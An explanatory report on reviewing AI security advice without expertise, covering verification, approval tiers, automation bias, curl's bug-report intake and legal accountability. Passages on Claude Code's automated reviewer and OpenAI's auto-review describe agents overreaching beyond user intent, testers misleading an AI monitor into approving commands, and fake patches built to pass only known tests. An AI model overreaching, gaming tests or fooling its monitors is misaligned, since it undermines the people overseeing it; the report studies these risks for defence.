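Security models can also make the same mistake because they share the same evidence. Two models that read the same alert, for example, both lack the backup schedule, even if they come from different vendors. A reviewer may therefore gain more by giving the second model the backup log and withholding the first model's explanation than by buying the second model from a different vendor.

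### Exploits, trials and tests

A reviewer can also rely on what happened when a person or program ran the software. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a person can check a bug report because it claims that a particular input makes the program fail. The strongest demonstration of a security flaw is an exploit, an attack that someone else can reproduce.

A working exploit shows that a flaw is real, but not that it endangers a particular company. Anthropic notes that exploits Claude wrote for Firefox worked only in a test environment without some of the usual protections, including the sandbox, which limits the damage an attack can do. Even a non-expert who doesn't understand the exploit can ask where it ran and whether those protections were on.

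Anyone can judge a trial of an update or changed setting on one machine by checking whether its user can still work. But if an update breaks one in ten of a large company's machines, a trial on one chosen at random will miss the problem 90% of the time, while a trial on 20 will miss it about 12% of the time. A trial also shows only whether the update causes trouble, not whether it closes the security flaw.

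Finding out whether a patch closes the flaw requires testing for the flaw itself. Preferably, someone other than the patch's author does this, because the author could write a fake fix that passes only the tests they have seen. AI systems can write such tests. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers rules a program should obey and then searches for inputs that break them. The agent found bugs in widely used software, but the researchers validated its findings extensively by hand before reporting them. A model may infer a rule that the program's developers did not intend.

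Anthropic tested how much it helps to give a model the rules that software is supposed to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes the experiment, in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs that broke such rules. With only the source code, it found 11 by reviewing the code and eight by trying to argue informally that the code was correct. When the researchers supplied the rules, it found 20 and 21, respectively.

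The comparison overstates how much a person would help by writing down the rules in advance, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that each bug broke, which is a strong hint about where to look. Newer models also depend less on the rules. Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by reviewing the code without them, though memory may have contributed, since recent models recalled most of the bugs disclosed through 2024. It found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised.

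### Machine-checked proofs

A test covers only the inputs that someone tries, but a proof can cover every input of a given kind. First someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Then a person or an AI system writes a proof that the program meets the specification. Software called a proof checker examines every step, so the reviewer doesn't need to understand the proof.

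A proof checker is a better second opinion than another LLM because it uses a completely different method, applying fixed rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how the checker Lean confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. The proof is about 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read. Programmers have written versions of Lean's core in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

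Until recently, proofs about software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned the libraries' existing tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points, where other programs call on a library, would not cause a crash under stated conditions. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs. The work also exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one that appeared only with an input of about 64 MB.

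This is the kind of evidence a non-expert needs, at least for the claim about crashes. If a library could crash under the stated conditions, the checker should reject any supposed proof that it can't, and anyone can see whether the checker accepted the proof. Someone still has to judge whether the proof concerns the right property, because a library that never crashes could still accept a forged password. According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic warns that the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof. The guarantees apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few office computers use, so most companies run different machine code from the code Claude verified.

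Keles wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He writes that people used to assume these properties were not trivial, because researchers' reputations depended on the quality of the work and peer reviewers examined it extensively. He estimates that AI has since increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, which weakens those safeguards. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions.

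Specifications can be wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), a critic's account of the software company Cryspen, describes an encryption library whose specification computed a different function from the official standard. A complete proof would have shown only that the library matched the wrong specification. But the project had set the checker to accept the relevant proof without checking it, so the checker never compared the library with the specification. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), writes that developers must be precise about what they verify and against which specification, and that the company has begun revising its documentation.

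A proof can also be sound while the software around it fails. In kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, a programmer tested a verified version of zlib, a file compression library. The 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code, but the programmer found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in the supporting software that every program written in Lean needs in order to run.

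A non-expert can help choose the property, because the people who run a business often know best what must never happen, such as one customer seeing another's invoices. But they usually can't read the specification that is supposed to express that property. If an AI system translates the specification into plain English, the translation also has to be checked, and the reviewer may need to pay an expert to compare it with the original.

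### The nightly transfer

In the earlier example, an IT employee's assistant identified a nightly transfer as a backup and recommended switching off the alert. The explanation helps only if it includes details the employee can compare with the backup software in a couple of minutes, such as the name of the backup job and the amount of data it sent.

A confidence score of 98% could help the employee decide which of the day's alerts to spend those minutes on, but it would not distinguish a backup from a theft that resembles one. The score also probably describes past transfers, whereas switching off the alert would hide future ones too.

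A second model given only the alert will probably also classify the transfer as a backup. The employee should give the second model the backup log, have it check for transfers that don't match any backup job, and escalate if the two models' answers differ.

The employee can also test what the recommendation would do. They could switch the alert off for a short trial and send a large, harmless file to an outside address when no backup is running. No alert would fire, which would show them that the change hides thefts as well as backups. They could then ask the assistant for a narrower rule that silences the alert only when the backup log records a job of the same size at the same time. If they repeat the test with the new rule, the alert should fire.

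An AI system might even prove that the new rule never silences the alert without a matching job in the log. The employee could rely on that proof without reading it, but it would not rule out that a thief had added a job to the backup software. To rule that out, the employee would have to check the list of jobs for any they did not set up.

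## Review procedures: what to approve, what to escalate and what to automate

An IT employee can check one nightly transfer properly in a few minutes, but an AI assistant may make dozens of recommendations a day. A review procedure sets out in advance which recommendations take effect without approval, which ones the reviewer decides on and which ones go to an expert.

### Approval tiers

Approval tiers sort recommendations by how much damage a wrong one could do and how easily someone could undo it. The organisation lists the actions its AI system can recommend, rates each one, and assigns it to software, a reviewer or an expert, so that people focus on the actions where a mistake would be serious. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the American agencies CISA and the NSA and with British, Canadian and New Zealand partners,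 recommends classifying AI agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working example in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project, because developers can review and undo those edits. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a second AI model for approval.

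Reversibility is easy to misjudge. A reviewer can switch an alert back on with one click, but that doesn't undo the theft of files copied while it was off. The reversibility rating should therefore depend on what could happen before anyone notices the mistake.

Approval should also apply to each action separately. In one of the agencies' scenarios, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. A reviewer who approved the whole request as routine patching would also have approved destroying evidence. The agencies advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

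Tiers don't make any recommendation more likely to be right. If closing an alert counts as minor, software may close the one that mattered.

### Automatic rollback

With automatic rollback, software saves the current settings, applies the change and restores the old settings if something breaks. A more cautious version restores them unless a person confirms within, say, ten minutes that everything still works. If a reviewer approves a firewall change that cuts off their own access, they can't confirm it, so the software restores the old settings and their access.

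Rollback only helps when a person or system detects the damage, as when a payroll program crashes. Wrongly silencing an alert causes no visible failure that would trigger a rollback, so an expiry date is more useful there. If the alert comes back on after 30 days unless someone checks again and renews the decision, a wrong approval hides thefts for a month instead of indefinitely.

### How approval becomes a habit

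People who approve nearly every request may stop reading them. The best figures come from makers of programming agents, because these agents ask permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of such requests, while the company's earlier figure was 93%.

A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

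That decline looks like habit, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. But even early in a session, more than four in five approved the command, so shortening the queue would not be enough.

Long queues also lead people to stop reviewing. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking. OpenAI has seen the same behaviour among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe this behaviour as one risk of frequent approval requests. Another is that fatigue, lack of expertise or both lead users to approve commands they don't fully understand.

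### A second approver

Under two-person approval, a recommendation takes effect only if two people accept it. This protects against one person's slip, a dishonest employee or a single stolen account, but it does little when neither person can check the advice.

If neither of two reviewers can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, requiring both to approve blocks more recommendations without making the approved ones more likely to be right. Suppose each reviewer rejects 10% at random. If they decide independently, together they will reject 19% of the wrong recommendations (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) and 19% of the right ones. Real reviewers may not be independent, since both read the same explanation and the second often knows that the first approved. In Skitka's flight simulator, pairs of students made as many automation errors as students working alone.

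A second approver adds more if they know something the first doesn't. For example, an IT employee who knows the backup schedule could be paired with an outside analyst who knows how thieves copy files. It also helps if the second approver starts from the evidence rather than the AI's explanation. Anthropic designed its automated reviewer this way. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

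### Escalating to an expert

A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to check a recommendation can escalate it to an expert who has that knowledge. The reviewer sends the expert the recommendation, the raw evidence and a deadline, and takes a temporary precaution if one is available, such as blocking a transfer until morning.

A rule to "escalate if unsure" fails when the reviewer doesn't know enough to recognize a reason for doubt. Better triggers are facts a non-expert can observe, such as a backup log that doesn't match the transfer or an action that belongs to the highest tier. Software can also use simple triggers. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

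An in-house expert knows the systems but may have a long queue. An outside expert has to learn what is normal in the company, so the reviewer should send details such as the backup schedule with the alert. Either expert may follow the AI's verdict if they see it before judging the alert themselves, as about half the analysts did in Microsoft's phishing trial when the agent had wrongly cleared an attack.

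### Logs, audits and planted errors

A decision log records who accepted what, when and why. When someone discovers an intrusion, the log lets them find every approval that relied on the same bad assumption, though it prevents few mistakes by itself. Reviewers who are asked only for a reason soon start writing "looks fine", so the form should require them to name the fact they checked, for example "02:00 backup job, 41 GB". The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise denying agents write access to logs, so that a faulty or hijacked agent can't alter the record.

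In a random audit, software selects some of the accepted recommendations, and an expert investigates them without seeing the AI's verdict. This can uncover mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden, but small audits give only crude estimates of the error rate. Finding no errors in 60 accepted recommendations can't rule out an error rate of 5%, because at that rate an audit of 60 would find none about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). If only one alert in 10,000 is linked to an attack, a small random audit will almost never include such an alert.

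An organization can measure how often a reviewer catches wrong recommendations by planting some. An expert writes them, mixes them with real ones and makes sure that approving the planted ones has no effect. If the reviewer rejects 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. Someone also has to count the correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect catch rate. The result applies only to mistakes like the planted ones, and an expert can't plant a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

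### Should anyone review the all-clears?

Microsoft's phishing agent closes the emails it judges harmless, and no analyst looks at them. Bono defends this with the results of his trial. Most reported emails are harmless, so checking the agent's "harmless" verdicts takes up much of the analysts' time. Seeing such a verdict also makes analysts more likely to judge an email harmless, even when the verdict is wrong, so Bono sees little benefit in having them review these emails. He argues that skipping them doesn't reduce protection, because analysts who skipped them would find about as many attacks as analysts without AI.

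But the analysts still caught about half of the planted misses. Suppose the agent flags 80 of every 100 attacks, as in one of Bono's scenarios. Analysts who see only the flagged emails would recognise 88% of those attacks, or about 70. If they also reviewed the emails the agent cleared, they would catch 54% of the other 20, bringing the total to about 81. Bono compares the 70 with the 79 that analysts found without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss of ten. The comparison also doesn't show whether analysts who have the agent should review the emails it clears.

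The 11 extra attacks would come with many false alarms, so Bono may still be right about how analysts should spend their time. More seriously, unless someone checks the all-clears, analysts won't learn how often the agent is wrong to clear an email. An attacker who finds an email that the agent clears could keep using it.

Having an expert check a random sample is a reasonable compromise. If the agent clears 1,000 emails a week and 50 of them are attacks, a random sample of 100 will contain about five. An expert who finds those five leaves 45 undiscovered, so the audit protects few people that week. But the company learns that about one all-clear in 20 is wrong, and can search the rest for similar emails.

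Anthropic has gone further and made automated review the default for most Claude Code users. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, or 89%. The human testers stopped only six of the 116 it allowed. Requiring both the reviewer and a human to approve each command would therefore have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the comparison itself and used clearly dangerous commands, whereas real mistakes are often harder to spot. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, though it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

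In an illustrative 10,000 actions by OpenAI's programming agent, 720 needed permission. An AI reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so automation left only three questions for a person. Answering three questions is much less tiring than answering 720, but these three are probably among the hardest, so a non-expert may be the wrong person to answer them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the AI reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer does not guarantee security.

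Tilbury and Flowerday surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response and found that they preferred the work to be done entirely by people or entirely by software. The researchers recommend introducing automation gradually. Their survey measured preferences, so it can't establish which arrangement catches more attacks. The result also contrasts with research cited by Hahn and colleagues, in which analysts favoured delegating low-risk tasks first and building trust from there. Both results would make sense if analysts mainly want to know who is responsible for each task. Sorting alerts into tiers can make this clear, with software closing some kinds and people investigating the others from start to finish.

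### What official guidance asks of a non-expert

Government agencies have written more about when a person must approve an action than about what that person must know. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. For high-stakes actions, they also recommend that several AI agents agree. They tell organisations to build AI literacy but set no standard of expertise for the approver, so an office manager's approval would satisfy the guidance. Their advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks probably protects a non-expert more than the approval step does.

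CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, covers equipment that controls physical processes, such as water treatment. It warns that staff who lack expertise may misinterpret AI output or be unable to deal with a malfunction. It recommends training them to compare the output with other evidence, such as a temperature sensor or their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is wrong. Staff can make this comparison even if they can't follow the AI's reasoning. The paper also recommends written procedures and putting AI recommendations through the organisation's existing process for approving changes.

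The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises individuals and ordinary organisations to treat an LLM's output as a suggestion, to have a person review high-impact output, and to prevent AI answers from changing security settings without checks. It also says that a qualified person or trusted source should check any answer that affects security, safety, money or a legal position. This is the clearest instruction for a reviewer who lacks expertise, but taken literally it covers every security recommendation, and a small firm could hardly pay an expert that often. Because the advice also accepts a "trusted source", an expert may not always be needed. For example, the backup software's log may be enough to settle a question about a backup.

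### How curl changed its intake

Experts also need a procedure when AI produces more claims than they can check. Outsiders report suspected security flaws to the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, and the maintainers decide which are real. In 2025 and early 2026, AI-generated junk reports took up much of their time.

According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, Stenberg first required reporters to declare whether they had used AI. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed some publicly, which helped, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. It also moved its intake from HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, to GitHub, where it develops the software. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called the move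 to GitHub a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

The reports then became better and more numerous. The share that described a real vulnerability was back to about 15% or 16%, and nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (daily.dev). In a post quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Ending the rewards may have discouraged junk, but AI tools improved over the same period, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

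Good reports take longer to assess than obvious junk, and the maintainers were overworked. They stopped accepting reports for a month in the summer. Stenberg wrote that only seven reports arrived in the first week after intake reopened in August, and that one described a real flaw.

Since 26 October, curl has used a form of tiered approval. Reporters submit flaws they consider low or medium severity on a public page, and only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg has invited outsiders to scrutinise the maintainers' assessments of the public reports. This brings in more reviewers, but attackers can also read the page, and reporters have to judge the severity before any maintainer does. Reporters who are in doubt can still report privately.

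A reviewer who approves AI security advice without the expertise to check it can introduce a vulnerability. An AI scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. One of the other reports had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

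### A procedure for a company of 60

The company in the running example has one IT employee and no security expert. Before anything goes wrong, it should agree on a price and a response time with an outside consultant. The employee, a director and the consultant can then sort the recommendations the AI is likely to make into tiers.

| Recommendation | Who decides | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Install a routine update | Software | A few trial machines first, with automatic rollback |
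| Isolate one laptop | Software | The employee reviews it the next working day |
| Close one alert | Employee | A record that the AI did not write must match |
| Switch off an alert or open a path through the firewall | Employee and consultant | A narrow rule with an expiry date |
| Take the sales system offline | Director judges the cost, consultant the evidence | Block the suspicious connection while they decide |
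| Wipe a machine or delete logs | Consultant | Keep a copy first |

For the nightly transfer, the employee checks the backup log, the receiving account and the list of backup jobs. If everything matches, they close that night's alert and record the job's name and size. To stop the alert from returning every night, they propose a rule that silences it only when a matching job exists. The consultant approves that rule once, and it expires after 90 days.

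The company can estimate when calling the consultant is worth the money. Suppose an hour of the consultant's time costs $200, a theft would cost $25,000, and the consultant would always recognise and stop one. Calling is then worthwhile if the chance of theft is above 0.8%. In the earlier example, one transfer in 100 was a theft, so the expected loss before any check is $250, and calling is barely worthwhile. A matching log reduces the chance of theft to about 1 in 4,850 and the expected loss to about $5, so the employee can close the alert. A mismatch raises the chance to about one in three and the expected loss to more than $8,000, so the employee should block the transfer and call the consultant at once.

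Some decisions should go to the consultant whatever the estimate, because the employee is in no position to make that estimate. These include decisions about actions the company can't undo, lasting reductions in monitoring, and any sign that an attacker is already inside. If the employee can't reach the consultant in time, they should choose the precaution that is easiest to reverse, such as disconnecting the machine.

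Twice a year, the consultant could spend half a day investigating 20 closed alerts chosen at random and planting ten wrong recommendations in the employee's queue. At $200 an hour, this would cost about $1,600 a year. Ten planted errors are too few to measure precisely how often the employee catches them, but if the employee accepts eight, the company has good reason to send more of those decisions to the consultant.

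## Who answers for a decision the approver could not check

A review procedure specifies who decides on each recommendation. When an approved recommendation turns out to be wrong, people also ask who is responsible, and "responsible" can mean four different things.

A person is responsible for a task if it is part of their job, as checking alerts may be for an IT employee. They are accountable for a decision if someone else is entitled to demand that they explain it and put things right. They are legally liable if a court or regulator can make them pay or otherwise penalise them. They are blamed if others think they did wrong and hold it against them, whether or not they did.

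Being responsible can mean having a task, being accountable, owing compensation or deserving blame, and these often fall on different people. An AI assistant can do the task of identifying a transfer, but nobody can fine or dismiss it. A director who has never seen an alert can be accountable for the arrangements under which someone else closed one. A company can owe its customers compensation even if none of its staff deserves blame. One security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor is responsible when an LLM makes a mistake, and each of them could be responsible in a different sense.

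### The argument from knowledge and control

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle excused people for what they did under compulsion or through ignorance. Many later philosophers have accepted some version of both conditions, and together they give a non-expert reviewer a defence:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they could have known that their decision risked it and had enough control to prevent it.
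2. A non-expert reviewer could not tell that the recommendation was wrong.
3. The reviewer had little control, because other people chose the AI system, decided what information it would receive and set the reviewer's workload.
4. Therefore, it is unfair to blame the reviewer for the harm.

The second premise is not always true. A reviewer who knows nothing about how thieves copy files may be able to open a backup log and see that no job ran that night. If they had the log and two minutes to read it, their lack of technical knowledge does not excuse their failure to do so. The premise holds when the reviewer has no such evidence, or has checked it and found nothing wrong. A reviewer who approves a theft after such a check has been unlucky rather than careless.

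A reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad can only refuse all of it or a random part, which gives them very little control over whether a particular theft succeeds. The fact that they could have refused is therefore a weak objection to the third premise.

### Approving without asking for help

Aristotle also noted that we punish people for their ignorance when it is their own fault, for example because they were drunk. This suggests a better reply to the argument. The reviewer may not have known the advice was wrong, but they knew they couldn't check it. Their mistake was to approve it anyway instead of asking someone who could.

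The reply is strong because it relies only on knowledge that the reviewer had, but it fails if the reviewer had nobody to ask or could not realistically ask. Suppose an AI assistant makes 30 recommendations a day and a consultant needs 15 minutes for each, at $200 an hour. Escalating all of them would cost $1,500 a day, which few small companies would pay. The employee therefore has to approve most of them without help, and others can fairly criticize only the choice of which ones to escalate. Choosing well can take expertise, and the company has little ground to criticize the employee's choice if it provided no rule to follow or complains about every invoice from the consultant.

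Much of the blame then moves to whoever set up the arrangement, such as a director who let the IT employee approve this kind of advice alone. The director may know even less about attacks than the employee does. But to see the risk in that decision, they needed to know only that the employee couldn't check the advice, and they could have found that out by asking. They also had control that the employee lacked, since they could pay for more of the consultant's time or limit what the assistant was allowed to recommend.

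Another argument for holding reviewers to account is that it makes them more careful, whether or not they deserve blame. There is some evidence for this. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a simulated flight made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those people had instruments that would expose the computer's mistakes, so being more careful could help them catch errors. A reviewer who has no way to check recommendations may just refuse more of them, both good and bad.

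### The moral crumple zone

People often blame the reviewer even when it is unfair. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had limited control over it. That person protects the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought too much water was flowing. Newspapers reported the accident as human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

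Rules about what counts as a malfunction can have the same effect. Elish explains that, under certification standards, an aircraft's autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency. If the pilot then fails to cope with the sudden handover, the failure can only be the pilot's under those standards. Similarly, when a vendor sells an AI assistant as a source of advice for people to validate, a wrong recommendation can take effect only after someone approves it, so there is always a human error to blame.

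A similar case arose in security before AI assistants existed. In 2017, attackers stole personal data on about 147 million people from the American credit-reporting company Equifax through a software flaw that already had a patch. Richard Smith, who had just stepped down as chief executive, told Congress that one employee had failed to pass on the instruction to install the patch and that a software scan had failed to find the unpatched system. Much of the press coverage was about the employee. But managers who let a company's safety depend on one person passing on a message have left it without a backup, and the scan had given Equifax's managers a false all-clear.

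An operator in a moral crumple zone isn't necessarily blameless. Before saying that blame is misplaced, one has to work out how much the operator could have done. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Elish, the software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. But federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. She could have watched the road, whereas a non-expert reviewer can study a malicious command for an hour without seeing anything wrong.

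The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had almost no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned, and because months of inquiry had passed before the accidents became widely known. Both factors could help a non-expert reviewer avoid blame, since intrusions also often come to light slowly. But investigators can find the reviewer's name in a decision log on the first day. Elish studied a handful of well-known accidents and how the public perceived them, so we can't infer from her work how often blame is misplaced or how courts would divide liability.

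### Green's case against requiring human oversight

A law that requires human review may make matters worse if reviewers can't do what it expects of them. Green (2021) argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after examining 41 policy documents on tools such as scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. He finds two flaws. First, most of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. Second, requiring them to do so makes a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt, then shifts accountability from the leaders who adopted it to the staff who use it.

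Vendors and agencies can promote an algorithm as better than human judgement and, when critics point to its mistakes, reply that a human makes the final decision. Green cites the case of a man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The companies behind the technology also blamed the people who used it.

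Green argues that even if staff caught every mistake, a policy requiring human oversight would still make leaders and vendors less accountable for choosing the system. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then help decide whether to approve the algorithm.

The first flaw Green identifies applies less to some security recommendations, because an IT employee can look up whether a backup ran last night, while a judge can't look up whether a defendant will be arrested next year. Green also acknowledges that the child-abuse hotline staff described earlier overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Requiring reviewers to check a fact is reasonable when they have one to check, but his criticism seems right when they don't. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher quoted in IAPP's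 *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people stop worrying about AI once a human looks over its decisions.

A small firm could meet Green's demand for evidence with little effort, even if, as another reply holds, his full remedy would be too much for a firm with no public to consult about its alert software. Before letting an employee approve advice alone, a director could list the mistakes the employee should be able to catch, then plant a few as a test. If the employee misses most of them, the director can't later claim to have relied on human oversight.

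### What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring a competent reviewer, but only for "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, which develops the system, must supply it in a way that enables the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limitations and to remain aware of automation bias. *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation that gave the job to someone who couldn't judge the output, and offered them no help, would have difficulty meeting that standard.

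Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that Article 14 is, as far as they know, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They think Article 14 puts the duty in the wrong place. The provider must make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bias occurs in the deployer's organisation, and its causes include motivation and working conditions that the provider doesn't control. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a system requires establishing what the right decision would have been, which is often difficult.

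Awareness is also of limited use to a non-expert reviewer, since many of the laypeople in the chatbot experiment distrusted the chatbot's bad advice and followed it anyway. Article 26's competence requirement would help such reviewers more.

Most security tools, however, probably fall outside both articles. AI used in critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, is high-risk if it serves as a safety component. Recital 55 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. A recital helps courts interpret a law but is not binding. The Commission, however, reads the Act the same way. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives an AI system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intruders as an example of a system that is not high-risk. The law firm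 McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, draws the same conclusion from the Commission's draft guidelines.

The boundary is less clear for tools that can act. The Commission's exempt example only alerts security staff and runs independently of the systems that control the grid. But the Commission counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns. A security tool that could disconnect a grid's control computers would resemble both. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, adds to the doubt by stating that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety qualify as safety components, with no exception there for cybersecurity.

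The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties without changing the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as lifts and toys. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Article 26 is therefore unlikely to become a legal duty for an ordinary company whose assistant sorts alerts, but it is a sensible standard to adopt voluntarily.

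### Duties that stay with management

Other laws hold management to account for security whatever tools the organisation uses. The broadest in Europe, the NIS2 directive, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and food. A company with 60 staff in a listed sector is large enough to be covered. Article 20(1) requires management bodies to approve the organisation's measures against cyber risks and to oversee how staff carry them out. National law must also allow those bodies to be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on such measures.

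Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU come under a separate regulation called DORA. Article 5(2) gives the management body "ultimate responsibility" for managing the firm's information technology risks. New York's financial regulator goes further in one respect, by requiring a firm's highest-ranking executive and its security chief to sign a statement each year that the firm materially complied with the regulator's cybersecurity rule, or to admit that it did not. The rule also requires the firm's board or equivalent to understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, although the board may use advisers.

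Under rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must also describe each year how its board and managers oversee cyber risks. The rules don't penalise a company for suffering a breach, but it could be in trouble for misleading investors if it told them that experts reviewed its AI system's decisions when office staff were approving them.

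None of these laws makes an exception for mistakes that began with an AI system. They mostly cover an organisation's arrangements, so a single wrongly closed alert would rarely put management in breach. A regulator would be more interested in why someone without security training could switch off monitoring on their own.

### Can a director rely on AI as on an expert?

Directors have always approved things they couldn't check, and company law protects them when they do so sensibly. The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026) explains how this works in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Under section 141(e) of the state's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on sources such as company records, officers, employees and outside experts chosen with reasonable care. If AI advice counted as expert advice, a director could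 approve it with the same protection.

AI advice probably doesn't count towards the legal protection for directors who rely on advice. Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) argues that the protection assumes someone is accountable for the advice. Directors can question a human expert, who has professional duties and a reputation to lose. An AI tool offers no such assurance, and its raw output isn't naturally a company record. Goodwin therefore advises directors to test the output and treat it as one input among several. The wording of California's equivalent law supports the same conclusion because, according to a lawyer's note on JD Supra, it covers information only from specified kinds of people, such as officers, employees, lawyers and accountants.

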